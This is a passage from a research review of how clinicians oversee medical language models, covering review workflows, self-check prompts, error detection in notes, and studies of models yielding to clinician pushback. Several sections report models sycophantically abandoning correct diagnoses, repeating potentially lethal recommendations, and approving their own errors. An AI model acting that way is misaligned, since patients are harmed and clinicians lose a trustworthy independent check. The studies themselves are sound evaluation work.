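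The 40% saving also leaves out the work that follows a rejected message. If each of the four rejected cases had gone on to a full consultation, average physician time would have risen from 60% to about 67% of a consultation, and the saving would have fallen to a third. Patients' questions about the message would reduce it further. Comparing with text consultations also makes the saving look larger, because physicians usually type more slowly than they talk.

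Reviews of g-AMIE cases took slightly longer than reviews of cases from human clinicians, probably because the notes were wordier. In later interviews, seven of the reviewing physicians described editing as mentally demanding. They tried to make one note suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. They could only send the message or request a follow-up, and they wanted other options, such as calling the patient, scheduling tests or arranging emergency care. These options would have been useful for the woman with signs of bleeding.

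In Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) caution that actors are not an exact substitute for real patients and that the 60 scenarios do not represent ordinary practice. They also warn against concluding that g-AMIE is better than clinicians, because the researchers designed the workflow for an AI system and the clinicians had never trained in it. Physicians who normally give advice during a consultation had to avoid doing so. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the research.

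### Chat, visual displays and voice

Physicians using the cockpit have to read a long note, but clinicians may read only part of what a model writes. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 American clinicians work through two complex cases based on real hospital patients. In 86% of the encounters, the clinicians used the chat to look up facts, such as the dose of an antibiotic. In 70%, they scanned the answer for a number, drug name or sign of agreement instead of reading all of it.

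One clinician said he was only looking for the part about whether his plan was acceptable. Reading this way is reasonable when a clinician needs one fact and discards the rest, but it is riskier with a drafted reply, because the patient receives the sentences the clinician skipped. The 70% figure is approximate, because the researchers used an AI model to classify each transcript five times, and the runs agreed only modestly on how clinicians had read the answers (a kappa of 0.33), although a researcher made the final decision.

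Seven clinicians used the chat as they liked. For parts of one case, the other five first had to write a note to a specialist, summarizing the patient and asking a question, and then give it to the model. These five read the model's answers more critically. They checked whether the answer addressed their main concern, and one objected that the model had listed an assessment as a treatment step when it should have recommended oxygen. Writing the note may have helped by making them decide what mattered before they saw the answer. But with so few people in each group, the difference could also come from differences between the individuals or from the researchers' closer guidance.

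The same five clinicians looked at 14 visual designs for presenting a recommendation. They preferred designs that kept everything in view, such as cards that compared antibiotics side by side, and disliked having to zoom or open layers. They also liked a diagram that showed which drugs the system had ruled out and why. A diagram like this could expose a faulty step that a reader would miss in a long paragraph, but the researchers did not test this.

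The clinicians rejected percentages for expressing uncertainty. One said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence." Yet the most popular design gave each antibiotic a numerical score, such as 99 for the leading option. They seemed to want one option to stand out clearly. One praised a display for letting them "immediately know what it's pushing me toward". Such a display would be just as persuasive if the recommendation were wrong. In Qazi's second trial, physicians saw a confidence number beside a colored light, and some may have paid attention only to the color.

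Voice seemed less suitable for reviewing advice. A listener has to take in spoken output in order and cannot easily skip ahead or compare it with a lab result. One clinician described an ambient scribe that mixed up the speakers and recorded the doctor's remark about a swollen hand as the patient's complaint. Rahdari and colleagues discussed voice only in interviews, and the clinicians did not use the visual designs to make decisions. Their preferences are useful for choosing what to test next, but they do not show which format helps clinicians catch more errors.

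### Drafts beside the patient's data

Clinicians can check a draft more easily if the evidence for each statement is next to it. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor built on this principle for reports to patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, drafts each section to cover what happened, why it matters and what to do next, in that order. Charts of the patient's readings appear beside the text they support, and missing data are noted in the draft. The physician edits and approves everything on one page.

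Three physicians reviewed 24 draft reports and compared them with the reports they normally wrote by hand. On a ten-point scale where 5 meant equal to their usual practice, the drafts averaged 4.86 across 12 questions. The physicians estimated that they had changed 8.3% of the content and reported one minor safety concern and no critical ones.

However, the physicians did not think the system saved time. Their average rating for time and effort saved was 4.79, not significantly different from 5. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, in which physicians felt obliged to check the whole report because they were responsible for it, so a more accurate draft did not shorten their work. But the study relied on the physicians' impressions rather than measured times, and one physician rated the saving well below the other two.

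The eye surgeons spent about 21 seconds on a draft they approved unchanged, but most of the questions required only general knowledge. A report on one patient's blood pressure and medication contains many specific claims, and reading the charts beside them takes time even when every claim is right. Drafts may therefore save the least time when their sentences most need checking. The physicians in Zhang's study found information slightly easier to locate than usual (5.08 out of 10), but the study didn't test a version without the charts, so this result cannot show whether the layout improved their checking.

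Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a system may be more useful for deciding which patients need attention first. Their editor labels each case urgent, needing attention or stable. A fixed rule, independent of the model, also marks a case urgent if a patient with high blood pressure has missed the required daily readings. The software therefore flags these missed readings even if both the draft and the physician overlook them.

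## Tests of prompts that ask the model to check its own answer

Clinicians would have fewer errors to catch if software removed some before they read the draft. The cheapest way to attempt this is a self-check prompt, which asks a model to review its own answer and revise it if needed. It requires no extra data, training or staff.

### How the procedure works

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested a typical version on multiple-choice questions:

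1. The model receives a question with instructions to act as a board-certified physician, reason step by step and choose an answer.
2. A second prompt repeats the question and adds the model's answer and reasoning. It tells the model to act as a critical reviewer and look for factual errors and logical flaws.
3. If the model reports that it is satisfied, the answer stands. Otherwise it writes new reasoning and a new answer.
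4. The review starts again with the new answer, up to a limit of ten rounds.

Asking the model to check its answer adds no medical facts. If the first prompt didn't mention that a woman with a sore knee takes a blood thinner, the model will still lack that fact when it checks its ibuprofen advice. At best, it might add a question about her other drugs.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, describe the problem in terms of information theory. A model derives its first answer, a, from the question, x, and what it learned in training. Rereading a therefore gives it no information about the correct answer, y, that it could not already have obtained from x. With H as the remaining uncertainty,

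H(y | x, a) = H(y | x)

They conclude that a model revising its own work is mostly generating another answer with the first one in view. The equation does not rule out improvement, because a model rarely works out everything that follows from a question on its first attempt, and a second attempt can find something it missed. But an instruction to look for errors may also lead the model to abandon a sound answer, and its own fluent reasoning may lead it to keep a bad one. When Tao and colleagues told models to revise film-review ratings only if they found a specific error, the models revised far less often and lost less accuracy than when the prompt asked them to agree or disagree.

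Even a small amount of outside information can help. In a four-option mathematics test, self-checking without such information lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.1% to 79.1%. When the researchers told the model whether each answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct one, accuracy rose to 86.5%. GPT-4o still corrected only 33.4% of the answers it was told were wrong, about the rate expected from picking one of the other three options at random, so the feedback helped mainly by identifying which answers to change and which to keep.

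In a clinic, outside information could come from a guideline, a drug-interaction checker, a second model or an objection from the clinician. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites a system in which mandatory web searches cut hallucinations in clinical content from about 10% to 3%, although responses took three to five times as long.

### GPT-4o's answers before and after self-checking

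Zhan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three sets of medical questions. The last column shows the changes in accuracy as numbers of questions.

| Test | Model | Before | After | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exams (1,273 questions) | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 88.8% | about +13 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 76.0% | about +15 |
| HeadQA, Spanish specialty exams (244) | GPT-4o | 91.4% | 90.6% | −2 |
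| | GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts (500) | GPT-4o | 70.8% | 69.0% | −9 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 69.6% | −10 |

Across all 2,017 questions, GPT-4o gained about two correct answers. Extra rounds did not help much. Accuracy usually settled after the first few rounds, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA fluctuated without steadily improving.

GPT-4o approved more than 85% of its answers on each test at the first review. On PubMedQA, it had answered 146 questions incorrectly but reconsidered fewer than 75 answers, so it must have approved at least 72 wrong answers at that review. Zhan and colleagues suggest that errors on this test may come from misreading the evidence in an abstract, which another review cannot easily fix. They also suggest that the model may justify its first interpretation instead of questioning it.

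Like the before-and-after comparisons described earlier, these net changes don't show how many answers were corrected and how many were spoiled. On MedQA, GPT-4o started with about 155 wrong answers and 1,118 right ones. It could have gained 13 by correcting 13 answers and spoiling none, or by correcting 60 and spoiling 47. In the second case, the correction rate would be 39% and the spoiling rate 4.2%, and the gain could easily be due to chance. A hospital would also be replacing old errors with new ones, some of which might be more dangerous.

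Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted both kinds of change on tests outside medicine. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, self-checking raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 34.2% to 35.4%. The model changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so it corrected 16% of its wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right ones. At those rates, by the break-even formula given earlier, self-checking helps only if more than 63% of the first answers are wrong, and here about 66% were. The rates would probably be different on easier questions, but a self-check that helps with hard questions could still lower accuracy where the model is usually right.

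### Twelve prompting techniques and seven models

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested 12 prompting techniques, from direct answering to several passes of verification, on seven models and five medical datasets. Their paper, *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, is a preprint still under review. The models were open-weight, so a hospital can download and run them on its own computers.

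For the four main models, the researchers compared techniques with the baseline 176 times. Accuracy was significantly better in 52 comparisons, significantly worse in 54, and not clearly different in the other 70. Prompts for deliberate reasoning in a single pass raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average, while multi-pass verification lowered it by 1.5 points. The best technique raised accuracy by only 2.9 points.

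The results are so mixed that a hospital cannot assume a self-check prompt that worked elsewhere will work with its own model and documents. Large commercial models may also respond differently from the open-weight models in this study.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Eryılmaz and colleagues also asked the models each question ten times without a self-check and measured how much the answers varied. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy by only 0.15 points, but the variation helped identify answers that might be wrong.

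The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well disagreement distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also calculated how much accuracy would rise if the system withheld the half of its answers with the most disagreement.

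| Dataset | AUROC | Gain in accuracy among the remaining half |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong and disagreement identifies errors as well as it did on LongHealth. The error rate would be about 20% in the half of answers with the least disagreement and 40% in the other half. A clinician who checked only the half with more disagreement would review two-thirds of the errors and miss the rest. If disagreement helped only as much as it did for emergency patients, the clinician would miss about 43% of the errors.

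Disagreement cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. A model that has learned an outdated dose may give it in all ten answers. On the emergency data, average agreement was similar for right answers (0.83) and wrong ones (0.79). Eryılmaz and colleagues therefore recommend using disagreement for triage, but not treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct. A clinic could use disagreement to decide which drafts to read most closely, provided that someone still reads the others.

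### Models that approve their own errors

Asking a model whether its answer is correct can make it just solve the same problem again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six open-weight models, most of them small, answered the questions and then judged their own answers in a new conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

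The researchers also gave each model wrong answers from the other five without identifying their source. After adjusting for how readily each model accepted wrong answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself. This supports using a different model as the checker, although two models can still make the same mistake.

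Even when models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier errors, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. After five rounds of feedback and revision, models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initial errors, depending on the dataset.

A narrower check worked better. When a model's second answer disagreed with its first, the software turned the difference into a specific question about the image, such as whether a shadow was in the left or the right lung. A fresh copy of the model then answered that question without seeing either earlier answer. This procedure rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right answers they had accepted. More than half of the accepted answers in this experiment were wrong, so the procedure caught more errors than it raised false alarms. At the same rates, false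 alarms would outnumber caught errors if fewer than about 34% of accepted answers were wrong.

### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

Self-checking is more promising when a model can test an answer against explicit conditions. Stav and colleagues used logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that a long formula holds. Self-checking raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

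Some parts of a medical draft resemble these puzzles. A model can check a dose in a reply against the patient's record if it has both, but it has no comparable test for whether chest pain comes from the heart or the stomach.

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. Each model checked its own answer for an error. If it found one, it revised the answer using a correct example from a similar case, then decided whether to keep the revision. Accuracy improved significantly for three of the five models. One of the three rose from 76.9% to 85.9%, and the other two gained 2.0 and 1.2 percentage points.

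These models had an advantage over those in Zhan and colleagues' study because they could check their answers against the discharge summary and draw on an outside example. They could also reject a bad revision in the final step. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers adjusted its scores using 100 answers that medical students had reviewed, so the smaller gains are less certain.

Checking a whole reply is harder than checking separate facts. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026), a hypothetical 23-year-old woman taking isotretinoin for acne told GPT-4o that she might be pregnant. Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so three pharmacists thought she should stop taking it immediately. GPT-4o first advised stopping after a positive pregnancy test, but at the end of its reply it advised stopping immediately.

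The researchers then asked GPT-4o to fact-check the reply and, in a separate prompt, to find any contradictions. It identified 13 factual claims and judged them all true. In the consistency check, it missed the contradiction about when to stop the drug and suggested additions such as mental health support and more sensitive pregnancy tests. Yet it agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 separate statements about drugs. GPT-4o fact-checked the reply in 42 seconds, while the pharmacists took an average of 18 minutes. But a patient who relied on GPT-4o's verdict might have continued taking a dangerous drug while waiting for a test.

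### Warnings about invented facts

A prompt can also warn the model before it answers. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested whether models would notice false information in a patient's case. Physicians wrote 300 vignettes, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent syndrome or laboratory test. A response counted as a hallucination if it treated the detail as real, but not if it expressed uncertainty, questioned the detail or left it out.

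Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that six models hallucinated in an average of 66% of cases. A one-line warning that the input might contain inaccuracies reduced the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, had no real effect.

This is a larger benefit than most self-check prompts have produced, perhaps because the warning is more specific. It warns of false information in the input, whereas a general self-check asks the model to find an unspecified flaw in its own reasoning. But GPT-4o still accepted the invented information in almost a quarter of cases. The hallucination rate also does not measure whether the warning made models doubt real but unfamiliar diseases.

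### Prompts for finding errors in clinical notes

Researchers also give models a finished note and ask them to find an error. They often use MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that are either correct or contain one error inserted by annotators. Some texts come from exam questions and others from real hospital notes.

Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, started with the prompt that MEDEC's creators had used. With that prompt, GPT-5 was right about whether a text contained an error for 66.9% of texts, Grok 4 for 67.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 65.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 54.7%. About 51% of the texts contained an error, so flagging every text would have been almost as accurate as using Gemini.

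The researchers then used software that repeatedly rewrote the prompt after examining a model's mistakes on practice texts. The best version included instructions to be conservative and not to treat acceptable differences in medical practice as errors, along with medical examples such as the usual cause of a particular heart infection. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 78.5%, between the scores of two doctors in the original MEDEC study (79.6% and 71.6%). With the new prompt, GPT-5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed slightly more errors.

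*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the same collection, comparing a plain prompt with the same prompt plus ten practice cases. When the cases were random, the models found more errors but raised more false alarms. Compared with random cases, cases similar to the text under review reduced false alarms by about 15% and helped the models find 5% to 10% more of the erroneous sentences.

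The two groups disagree about the main weakness of plain prompts. Ahmed and colleagues found that models missed too many errors, especially unusual ones and those in notes full of abbreviations, while Myles and colleagues found that models flagged too many correct texts. The groups used different sets of models and different prompts, which may explain the disagreement.

As with the warning light described earlier, a smaller share of the model's warnings would be justified in a clinic than in MEDEC, because errors are rarer there. If 5% of notes contained an error, and a model correctly classified 78.5% of the notes with errors and 78.5% of those without, only 16% of its warnings would be justified.

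### Newer reasoning models

Results for GPT-4o may not apply to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often check their work as they go. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports what happened when researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning on mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, explicitly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases on one set of problems and 81.9% on another. Models from the R1 family rarely corrected the error explicitly on the first set, but in 55% to 78% of cases they still reached the right final answer with the error left in their written reasoning. A clinician who noticed such an error could wrongly reject a correct answer.

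Telling a model to check its answer may help little if it already does so. In a test by Stav and colleagues, self-checking raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy on difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions from 84.0% to 85.1%. The model changed 4.0% of all answers from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong. Tao and colleagues report that a second pass did not reliably improve the answers of GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 either.

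The errors that a strong model still makes may be the hardest to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but left most of those uncorrected.

Training may improve self-checking more than prompting does. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and could also assess solutions from other models. But these experiments with reasoning models and verification training did not use medical drafts. GPT-5's results on MEDEC are closer to clinical work, although GPT-5 was looking for errors that came from human annotators, not its own.

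## Tests of how models respond when a clinician corrects them

Unlike a self-check prompt, a clinician's objection can give a model new information, such as that the patient takes a blood thinner or that yesterday's scan was normal. But the objection can also be wrong, and a model that readily accepts good corrections may accept bad ones just as readily. The clinician may then mistake the model's agreement for a second opinion when it only repeats the clinician's own view.

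*Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three models, all now outdated, could correct physicians. The models answered questions about research abstracts after an exchange with a physician. When the physician was right 38% of the time, Mistral was up to 74% accurate, depending on the prompt. Llama 2 and Meditron were more sensitive to the choice of prompt than Mistral. Later studies also tested what happens when the model starts out right and the clinician is wrong.

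### Content steering and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. Clinicians can often see it, because the model tells them their diagnosis is correct. Content steering is harder to see, because the model presents the clinician's ideas as its own, sometimes after being explicitly told to work independently.

A model and a clinician can also think of the same diagnosis separately, so researchers have to subtract that overlap:

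steering = overlap after seeing the clinician's input − overlap without it

Suppose a clinician lists six diagnoses. The model names two of them when it sees only the case and five when it also sees the list. Steering is the 50-point increase in overlap, from 33% to 83%. A clinician who sees only the second answer cannot tell which three diagnoses the model added because of the list. When a model misapplies an editing instruction, however, the clinician can find the mistake in the text.

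### Sixty-one published cases

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured steering with 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each configuration handled every case 20 times under three conditions:

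1. The model saw only the case.
2. It also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's recommended next steps.
3. It saw a misleading version of that input. The researchers had deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

One patient had pernicious anemia, in which the body cannot absorb enough vitamin B12. The expert's list included that diagnosis, viral infection and blood cancer, and its next steps included a B12 test. The misleading list left out pernicious anemia, and its next steps included high-dose steroids.

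The models named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs when given only the case, and in 93.5% after they saw the expert's input. The share of runs with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The system prompt instructed the models not to mimic the clinician.

Expert input raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis in all 21 configurations, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The table shows how often selected models included the correct diagnosis.

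| Model | Case only | After expert input | After misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Some of the gain from expert input is copying, since a model that copied the expert's whole list would always include the correct diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. Expert input also made every configuration more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. Copying does not fully explain this improvement, although a short list from an expert makes the ranking easier.

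The gain also helps the clinician less than it appears to, because a clinician who supplies the correct diagnosis already knows it. The model is most useful when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, the situation simulated by the misleading input. Given that input, GPT-4o lost more than half of its ability to supply the missing diagnosis, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning lost none. Even GPT-5 without reasoning supplied it in about two-thirds of runs, so most of the newer models remained useful to a clinician who had the wrong diagnosis.

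### Repeating harmful recommendations

Clinicians rated 246 next steps in the misleading inputs as potentially harmful, using a World Health Organization scale. Mild harm, the lowest tier, means symptoms that need little or no treatment. Severe harm requires life-saving or other major treatment, and a step in the death tier would probably cause or hasten death. Based on the reported percentages, 27 steps were in that tier.

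GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each repeated 77.8% of the steps in the highest harm tier, death, in at least one of 20 runs. With high reasoning, GPT-5 repeated 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 11.1%. In 14 of the 21 configurations, the rate fell steadily as the potential harm increased, so most models filtered out some of the worst advice without a special prompt.

These figures include harmful steps that a model would have proposed anyway. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 39.0% of the mild steps at least once, but seeing the clinician's plan raised its average overlap with the harmful steps by no more than about half a percentage point, so it would probably have proposed most of the repeated steps anyway. Seeing the plan raised GPT-4o's average overlap by 34.2 points.

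### When the clinician and the model disagree

Lopez and colleagues also tested how models respond when a simulated clinician argues with them. They continued the conversations in which the model had seen the expert's input and listed the correct diagnosis, and asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. If it chose wrongly, the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. If it chose correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible alternative that had been hard to dismiss in the published case discussion.

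A model's corrigibility is the share of its wrong answers that it corrected, and its resilience is the share of its right answers that it kept. An ideal model would score high on both. Some models were conformist and gave in to almost any argument, while others were dogmatic and resisted good arguments as well as bad ones.

The last column of the table gives the probability that the clinician is right if the model gives in, calculated from these rates. The calculation assumes that the clinician and the model disagree, that one of them is right, and that each is equally likely to be right.

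| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Probability that the clinician is right if the model gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5, four reasoning settings | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% | about 80% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

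When GPT-4o changes its answer to agree with the clinician, the clinician learns almost nothing about who is right. Agreement from GPT-5 with reasoning is more informative, but that model also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments. If it kept its answer, the probability that the clinician is right would fall only from 50% to about 44%. These probabilities are rough, because the cases that a model got wrong were probably harder than those it got right.

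Lopez and colleagues link GPT-5's dogmatism to more reasoning. But the version without reasoning was a separate chat model, and the results hardly varied among the other version's four reasoning settings. Differences in training could therefore explain the gap between the two versions just as well as reasoning time.

In 20 of the 21 configurations, the models gave up correct answers more often for plausible alternatives than for weak ones. GPT-4o still gave up 78.5% of its correct answers for diagnoses that an expert would not have considered. The effect of giving reasons varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up 45.7% of its correct answers when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only named a diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up fewer with reasons (42.9%) than without them (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically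 but treat a bare assertion as authoritative, though they did not test this.

### Rank, track record and persistence

A clinician's title can also influence a model. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 exam-style questions. When given an answer that differed from its own, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to it in 3.5% of cases if the answer came from a medical student and in 14.4% if the same answer came from a specialist.

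A claimed track record had a larger effect. In one condition, the researchers told the model that in nine earlier cases the physician had been right and the model wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 then corrected 69.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 32.2% without this history, but it also abandoned 11.1% of its right ones, compared with 1.6%. A real record of this kind would be a good reason to defer to the physician, but the model could not check whether this one was real.

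GPT-4o's answers depended more on the explanation a physician gave than on the physician's rank. When a physician gave the correct answer with a sound explanation, GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of its errors, compared with 19.6% when the physician gave only the answer. When the physician gave a wrong answer with a false explanation, it abandoned 31.2% of its right answers, compared with 1.2% without an explanation. GPT-4o had written the false explanations itself in separate conversations, which may have made them unusually effective at changing its answers. A clinician who pastes in reasoning from another chatbot could create a similar situation.

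In other tests, Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that three physicians unanimously favored a particular wrong answer, and the model abandoned 22.0% of its correct answers. The rate fell to 0.7% when the prompt added that current guidelines supported the original answer, although the model never consulted a guideline. A system that retrieved the actual guideline might get the same protection without relying on an unverified claim.

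Repeated objections can also make a model more likely to give in. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophantic answers in 6.99% of multi-turn medical exchanges and 2.53% of single-turn ones. The multi-turn rate ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which simulated patients instead of clinicians, models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations. In nearly half of these, the new diagnosis was neither the model's original one nor the patient's. A model that changes its answer after an objection may therefore have become less stable without adopting the objector's view.

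Training a model to keep its answers under pressure can make it harder to correct. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) pressured nine models for three turns without giving them new evidence. A small Llama model kept 1.55% of its correct answers. After training on examples of a model defending correct answers under pressure, it kept 99.84%. But when the researchers gave the trained model valid evidence against its wrong answers, it corrected only 59.7% of them. A different training method produced a model that corrected 98.0% but gave up correct answers under pressure much more easily.

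### Keeping only the steps that recur

Models often repeated a harmful recommendation in some runs but not others. Lopez and colleagues therefore tested a majority filter, which runs the same prompt 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. The table shows averages over the 21 configurations.

| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one run | Repeated in more than half of runs |
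|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The fall from 32.1% to 5.3% overstates what a clinic would gain from the filter. A clinician normally asks once, and a step that appears in one run out of 20 would usually not appear in that answer. The published figures imply that a single answer would repeat, on average, 4% to 19% of the death-tier steps, so the filter's 5.3% could be a large improvement or none at all.

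The filter also removes useful advice. Of 214 helpful steps suggested by experts, it kept an average of 73.1% and discarded 20.5%, while the models never repeated the rest. The Gemini models kept the fewest helpful steps, at 51% to 55%. GPT-4o kept 95.8% of the helpful steps but also 29.6% of the death-tier ones, because it repeated the clinician's advice so consistently.

### Telling the model that the clinician is unsure

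Lopez and colleagues tested another remedy on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They added a statement of doubt to the clinician's input. The statement began, "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case," and asked the model for an unbiased independent analysis. They also tried a system prompt that described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes, and the two together.

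All three prompts restored the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost after misleading input. With the statement of doubt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs, slightly more than the 70.5% with the case alone. Expert input remained beneficial with all three prompts.

The supplement's example of a misleading input with the statement of doubt still lists the correct diagnosis, pernicious anemia, which the researchers should have deleted. If the actual prompts had also contained the correct diagnosis, the recovery would mean little. The mistake is probably only in the example, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis in about 90% of runs when the clinician's list contained it, well above 73.0%.

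The prompts also reduced the share of moderate-harm steps that the models repeated in more than half of runs, from 24.2% to 1.2%. The prompts were less reliable for the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the death-tier steps at least once without the prompts and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

If clinicians added the statement only when they felt unsure, it would not protect them from mistakes they were confident about. Software could add the statement to every message, since it did not reduce the benefit of good input in these tests. It is less clear whether the statement would make a model dismiss a fact that only the clinician knows, such as what a patient said.

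### Asking for an independent answer first

For conformist models, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" approach, in which clinicians get the model's answer before giving their own. For the patient with pernicious anemia, it could work like this:

1. The clinician writes down a private list of diagnoses and next steps, to limit anchoring.
2. In a new conversation, the clinician enters the history, examination and test results, without a suspected diagnosis or planned treatment.
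3. The clinician asks for a ranked list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps, and saves the answer.
4. Only then does the clinician share the private list and ask the model to compare the two, stating which patient finding justifies any change.
5. The clinician compares the model's second answer with its first.

A model's first answer might include pernicious anemia and a B12 test, while the clinician's private list has blood cancer and a plan to start steroids. If the second answer drops pernicious anemia and recommends steroids, the clinician can see that the change followed the list, not a new test result, and still has a reason to order the B12 test. Without the first answer, the clinician would see only that the model seemed to agree about the steroids.

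A case description can also steer the model, because the clinician chooses what to include and emphasize. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who described their symptoms in a way that favored a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell by about 7 to 39 percentage points in six older models, and prompts meant to counter the bias helped little. Much of the lost accuracy returned when a separate reasoning model made the diagnosis from the record of the conversation. That model may have been better at diagnosis, so separation alone may not explain the improvement.

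### Simulated and real clinicians

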